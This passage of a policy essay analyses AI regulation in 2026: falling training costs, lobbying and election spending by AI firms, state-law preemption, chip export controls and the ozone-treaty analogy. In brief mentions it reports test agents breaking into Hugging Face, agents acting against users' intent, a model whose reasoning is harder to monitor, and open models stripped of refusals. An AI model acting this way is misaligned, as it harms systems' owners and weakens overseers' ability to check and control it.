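After three years, the compute required falls by a factor of 27 at the slower rate and 216 at the faster one. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the cost of the training run falls from about $160 million to $6 million or $700,000. A model with this ability would drop below the EU threshold after about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

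These rates are very uncertain. The 2024 study gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, which implies a fall of between 6 and about 150 times over three years. The rate of sixfold a year is slightly above that range. The study used data up to 2023 and measured how well models predicted text or answered simple questions, which may be a poor guide to the skills that matter for misuse. Developers have since improved models greatly through further training after the text-prediction stage. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests a faster fall, but distillation may account for some of it, and the two companies may not have been equally efficient to begin with.

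A newcomer would have to spend more than the price of the final training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer could avoid repeating many failed experiments by reading published work, though leading developers now publish less than they used to.

Once someone has published a model with a given ability, the cost of training matters much less, because others only have to run it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

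### What a few months are worth

Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. If everyone can do three times as much with the same chips, a developer with 100 times as many chips as its rivals is still far ahead. In 2023 the researchers Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished an "access effect", in which more people gain a given ability, from a "performance effect", in which the leaders develop new ones. The newest and least understood abilities therefore appear first at a few firms and later spread to others.

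The best argument for regulating frontier developers is that their lead over open-weight models can give defenders time. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models match them six or seven months later, defenders have that long to use the stronger models to find and repair weaknesses. Rules on frontier developers also cover accidents at the firms themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web.

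How much time a rule gains depends on how open-weight developers keep up. Suppose open-weight models would normally lag frontier models by four months, and a law makes frontier developers test each model for two months before release. If open-weight developers learn mainly from released models, their progress is also delayed by two months, and the lag stays at four. If they advance independently, the lag shrinks to two months, and the law delays only the companies that obey it. The actual lag would probably fall somewhere in between.

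Whether a few months are enough also depends on the danger. A browser company can fix a flaw and update most users within weeks, but many hospitals run old software that they can't replace quickly. A new vaccine usually takes years to develop, and even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. A lag of four to seven months could therefore protect most browser users from a new kind of cyberattack, but it would leave little time to prepare for an engineered disease.

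## Whether AI companies and chip suppliers block or back regulation

By Olson's reasoning, the few rich firms that make frontier AI possible should be good at stopping rules they dislike. They have spent heavily on politics, but much of the money has gone to opposite sides of the same fights. Some have also asked Congress to regulate their own products.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the American watchdog group POGO. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The companies' own filings for the third quarter total $5.8 million, with $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI,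 according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The article attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, so the combined figure is approximate.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That fits the finding from other industries that large firms lobby more, no matter how many rivals they have.

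These totals don't measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic's filing covers child safety, export controls and a bill to make data centres pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI's covers security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

Election spending shows the division more clearly. Two networks fought over AI in the 2026 elections, both built around super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit.

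| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman ($25 million in 2026) and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
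| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Bores's Democratic primary in Manhattan in June was a real test. He was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost even though his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) estimates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on that race.

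The victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

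Campaign spending didn't always secure a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

Olson's theory explains part of this. Brockman's $25 million equalled almost half of what Leading the Future spent, so the group did not need thousands of small contributors. But the theory assumes that all members of a group share an interest, whereas executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of about five frontier developers, put money into rival campaigns. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections.

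### The campaign to override state laws

Technology trade groups want Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard, which American lawyers call preemption. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is little more reliable than its assumption about adoption.

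The campaign has done badly in legislatures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The companies had more success with the president. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. The campaign's clearest gain so far is probably in Colorado. The department and xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State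 AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

American politics usually favours whoever wants to stop a law, since a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. This helps companies that oppose new federal rules, but hurts them when they want Congress to preempt state laws, because states can keep legislating until it acts.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, was the bill closest to what the industry wanted. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In return for federal duties, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

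The Democrats then won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the bill's limit on the states into a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws and the federal law would override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

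### Nvidia and the export controls

Nvidia fits Olson's theory better than the AI developers do. Export controls directly reduce its sales, and with more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, it would receive most of the benefit from loosening them.

In 2025 Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before China could. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. With the White House's support, Nvidia got the measure removed from that year's defence bill. The administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would bring in $22 billion, about 4,400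 times the sum Banks mentioned, so even a small part of that revenue would justify one company paying for a campaign by itself.

None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 deliveries to China. Nvidia's political position collapsed in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the 12th over his personal ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. On 1 December Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China but denied that the company had knowingly broken the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

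Two days later the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence package, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences. A revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.
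- The Chip Security Act would require advanced processors to carry location tracking.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking equipment. It matters to ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

By early December, Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule in November against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres.

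Huang's best argument is that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its own chips. Amodei disagrees and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supports the restrictions too. AI developers compete with Chinese models and want more chips for themselves, so a rule that costs their supplier billions may help them. Firms at different stages of a supply chain can therefore disagree about regulation, even when there are few firms at each stage.

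### What the companies have supported

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed two other California bills on independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The first draft of AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

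In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A week later it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the requirement for outside audits. OpenAI had not previously supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

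Congress had enacted none of this by early December. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, goes further on testing before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model for dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

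The companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. It creates no legally enforceable duties, according to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

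Since then the White House has added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the only penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

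### Belief, rivals or a milder law

Companies might ask for regulation because they think AI is dangerous. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is suspicious of the industry, but he told Tom's Hardware that many of these views are "very genuinely held" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). OpenAI called for mandatory rules two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing fits sincere alarm, but it also fits a company that expects regulation and wants to influence it, as DuPont did after the discovery of the ozone hole. Anthropic's record is easier to explain as sincere belief, because the company supported a state law before the incidents of 2026 and gave money to a cause that most of the industry's donors opposed.

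On paper, the laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported burden the two companies but mostly leave alone the small, cheap competitors that threaten them. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Both it and the FRONTIER Act start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the best open-weight models with published estimates used about a twentieth of that. The companies may still want rules that burden their competitors, since fixed compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies. An audit programme that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion.

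The suspicion is stronger outside those laws. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which undercut theirs on price. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London who studies China's approach to AI, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies wanted to slow frontier development just then. She thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns. Gottheimer has also proposed a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Whether or not that is its purpose, the bill would remove competitors from an important market.

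A preference for one mild national law explains OpenAI's behaviour best. In 2024 it opposed a stricter Californian bill, arguing in part that the federal government should set such rules, though no federal rules existed then. In 2025 it asked California to treat developers that had joined federal or European safety schemes as complying with state law. The version of the FRONTIER Act that it partly endorsed in September would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas the act covered. Industry may have wanted federal clean air standards in 1970 for the same reason, according to the claim that Oates and Portney mention.

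The rewritten bill is a fair test of companies' motives because it includes audits but lets states keep stricter laws. A company that mainly wants relief from state laws should lose interest in it, while one that mainly fears the technology should still support the audits. OpenAI's support for state bills such as SB 813 is some evidence against the view that companies act purely from self-interest, although the bill's protection in lawsuits also makes it attractive.

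### Where the comparison with DuPont fails

DuPont backed the CFC treaty after an unexpected danger made regulation likely, and a treaty suited it better than strict American rules. Frontier AI developers were in a similar position by late 2026, though they differ from DuPont in other respects.

| | DuPont and CFCs | AI developers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule does | Cuts production, then ends it | Requires tests and reports, without limiting output | Closes part of the Chinese market |
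| What the firm can sell instead | Patented or hard-to-make substitutes at 5 to 10 times the price | The same models, after more testing | The same chips to other customers |
| Business at stake | 2% of revenue | Nearly all revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, much less at Google and Meta | $2.4 billion of less advanced chips sold to China in one recent quarter |
| Feared alternative | Strict American rules that spared European producers | Stricter state laws, or a stricter bill from a Democratic Congress | None, since it prefers looser controls |
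| Foreign rivals | Bound by the same treaty | Chinese developers, mostly outside American law | Huawei, which could gain from the rule |

Most importantly, AI companies have no separate, safer product that customers would pay more for if the law banned the current one.

Part of the difficulty is that customers pay for only some kinds of safety. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of models operating a computer, the share of results that went against what people intended fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Businesses will pay for that improvement because they don't want an agent that deletes the wrong files. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Being able to check a model's reasoning helps outsiders judge whether it is deceiving them, but few customers would pay extra for it. Some customers would rather have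 less safety, and they download open-weight models that programmers have altered to remove the refusals.

CFC substitutes had the same problem at first. The person who bought an ozone-friendly refrigerator got almost none of the benefit, so DuPont needed a law to create the market. A law could do something similar for AI by banning models that failed a safety test, so that companies with better safety research could sell while others waited. The accord and the laws in force don't include such a ban, and the American AI Security Act comes closest to one. Even under such a law, the safer company's advantage would last only until its rivals passed the test, whereas chemical companies could expect difficult production processes to keep competitors away for years.

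Nvidia has even less reason to change sides, because it sells every kind of chip the controls restrict and has nothing more profitable to offer Chinese customers in their place.

### The dispute over the ozone analogy

Writers on AI governance often cite the Montreal Protocol, but they disagree about whether it is encouraging. In September 2024, Dlal marked the treaty's 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, by praising it as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One commenter replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and simple substitutes, and was therefore a poor guide to climate change, AI or biosecurity. Another answered that AI was concentrated too, since a handful of companies in one country had all the frontier models. This commenter thought a government could pause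 them for a while without much difficulty, but did not recommend it or think it would make AI safe.

The sceptic is right about substitutes but understates how hard the problem was. The same concentrated industry resisted the EPA in 1980, when none of its candidate substitutes could compete with CFCs. Ozone became an easy problem partly because governments made clear they would act.

The optimist's point about a single country is out of date, since most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the leading models. But a pause in training is a better idea than it first seems, because it would leave every existing model on sale, whereas the ban on CFCs took away a product people were using. Users would lose only future improvements, which they would miss less than something they already had. The pause would hurt developers that fell behind rivals it didn't cover,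 so it would depend on an agreement with China.

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from countries that neither joined nor complied, which penalized staying out. Governments could similarly make access to advanced chips depend on joining an AI agreement. Only one company makes EUV machines and three make high-bandwidth memory, so non-members would find it harder to replace those supplies than to make CFCs. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips without offering a treaty in return, so China has a reason to build its own supply chain instead of joining.

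The small number of AI developers is therefore a reason to think governments could enforce a rule. It is a much weaker reason to think the developers would accept a rule that cut into their sales, because industry concentration did not cause DuPont to change its position.

### Whether rules would entrench the leading companies

A government that relies on a few firms may also make it harder for others to compete with them, as the CFC quotas did by shutting out newcomers. Von Thun, concerned about who writes the rules, warns against letting AI companies "form a safety cartel". The signatories of the White House accord are choosing their own auditors and setting minimum standards for internal controls. If the White House later gave those standards legal force, other companies would have to meet requirements designed around the methods and budgets of six of the world's richest firms.

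OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection, which companies may need to warn each other about security flaws without breaking competition law. But a broad exemption could also let them agree on release dates or on how quickly to develop new models, and it can be hard to tell whether competitors agreed to a delay for safety or to protect profits. Oye and Maxwell's "cartelization by regulation" could then happen in AI too.

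Supporters of regulation can reply that audits, unlike quotas, do not limit how many companies can train models. Rules can also be lighter for smaller companies. California's SB 53 requires companies that train a model above a compute threshold to publish a report on each new model they release and to report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the government takes too long, so a slow regulator could not keep a newcomer out indefinitely. Lawmakers can also limit exemptions from competition rules to sharing information about flaws and incidents.

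The reply works for the laws passed so far and less well for stricter ones. An open-weight developer may struggle to comply with a rule that requires approval after a model has changed substantially, because it can't control what other people do to the files. Independent assessment also takes expertise that governments mostly lack. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help companies but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace government reviews. If government agencies don't develop their own expertise, they will depend on the leading developers to tell them what is dangerous, much as governments depended on DuPont and Hoechst to tell them how soon they could do without CFCs.

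Von Thun proposes combining safety rules with competition rules, including requirements that would let customers move their data and AI agents between companies' systems. That would weaken the leading companies' hold on their customers, though it could make oversight more expensive if many more companies reached the frontier. But under the enforcement formula given earlier, having four equal firms instead of forty would hardly change what the government spends on enforcement, so saving on inspectors is a poor reason to protect a small group of incumbents.
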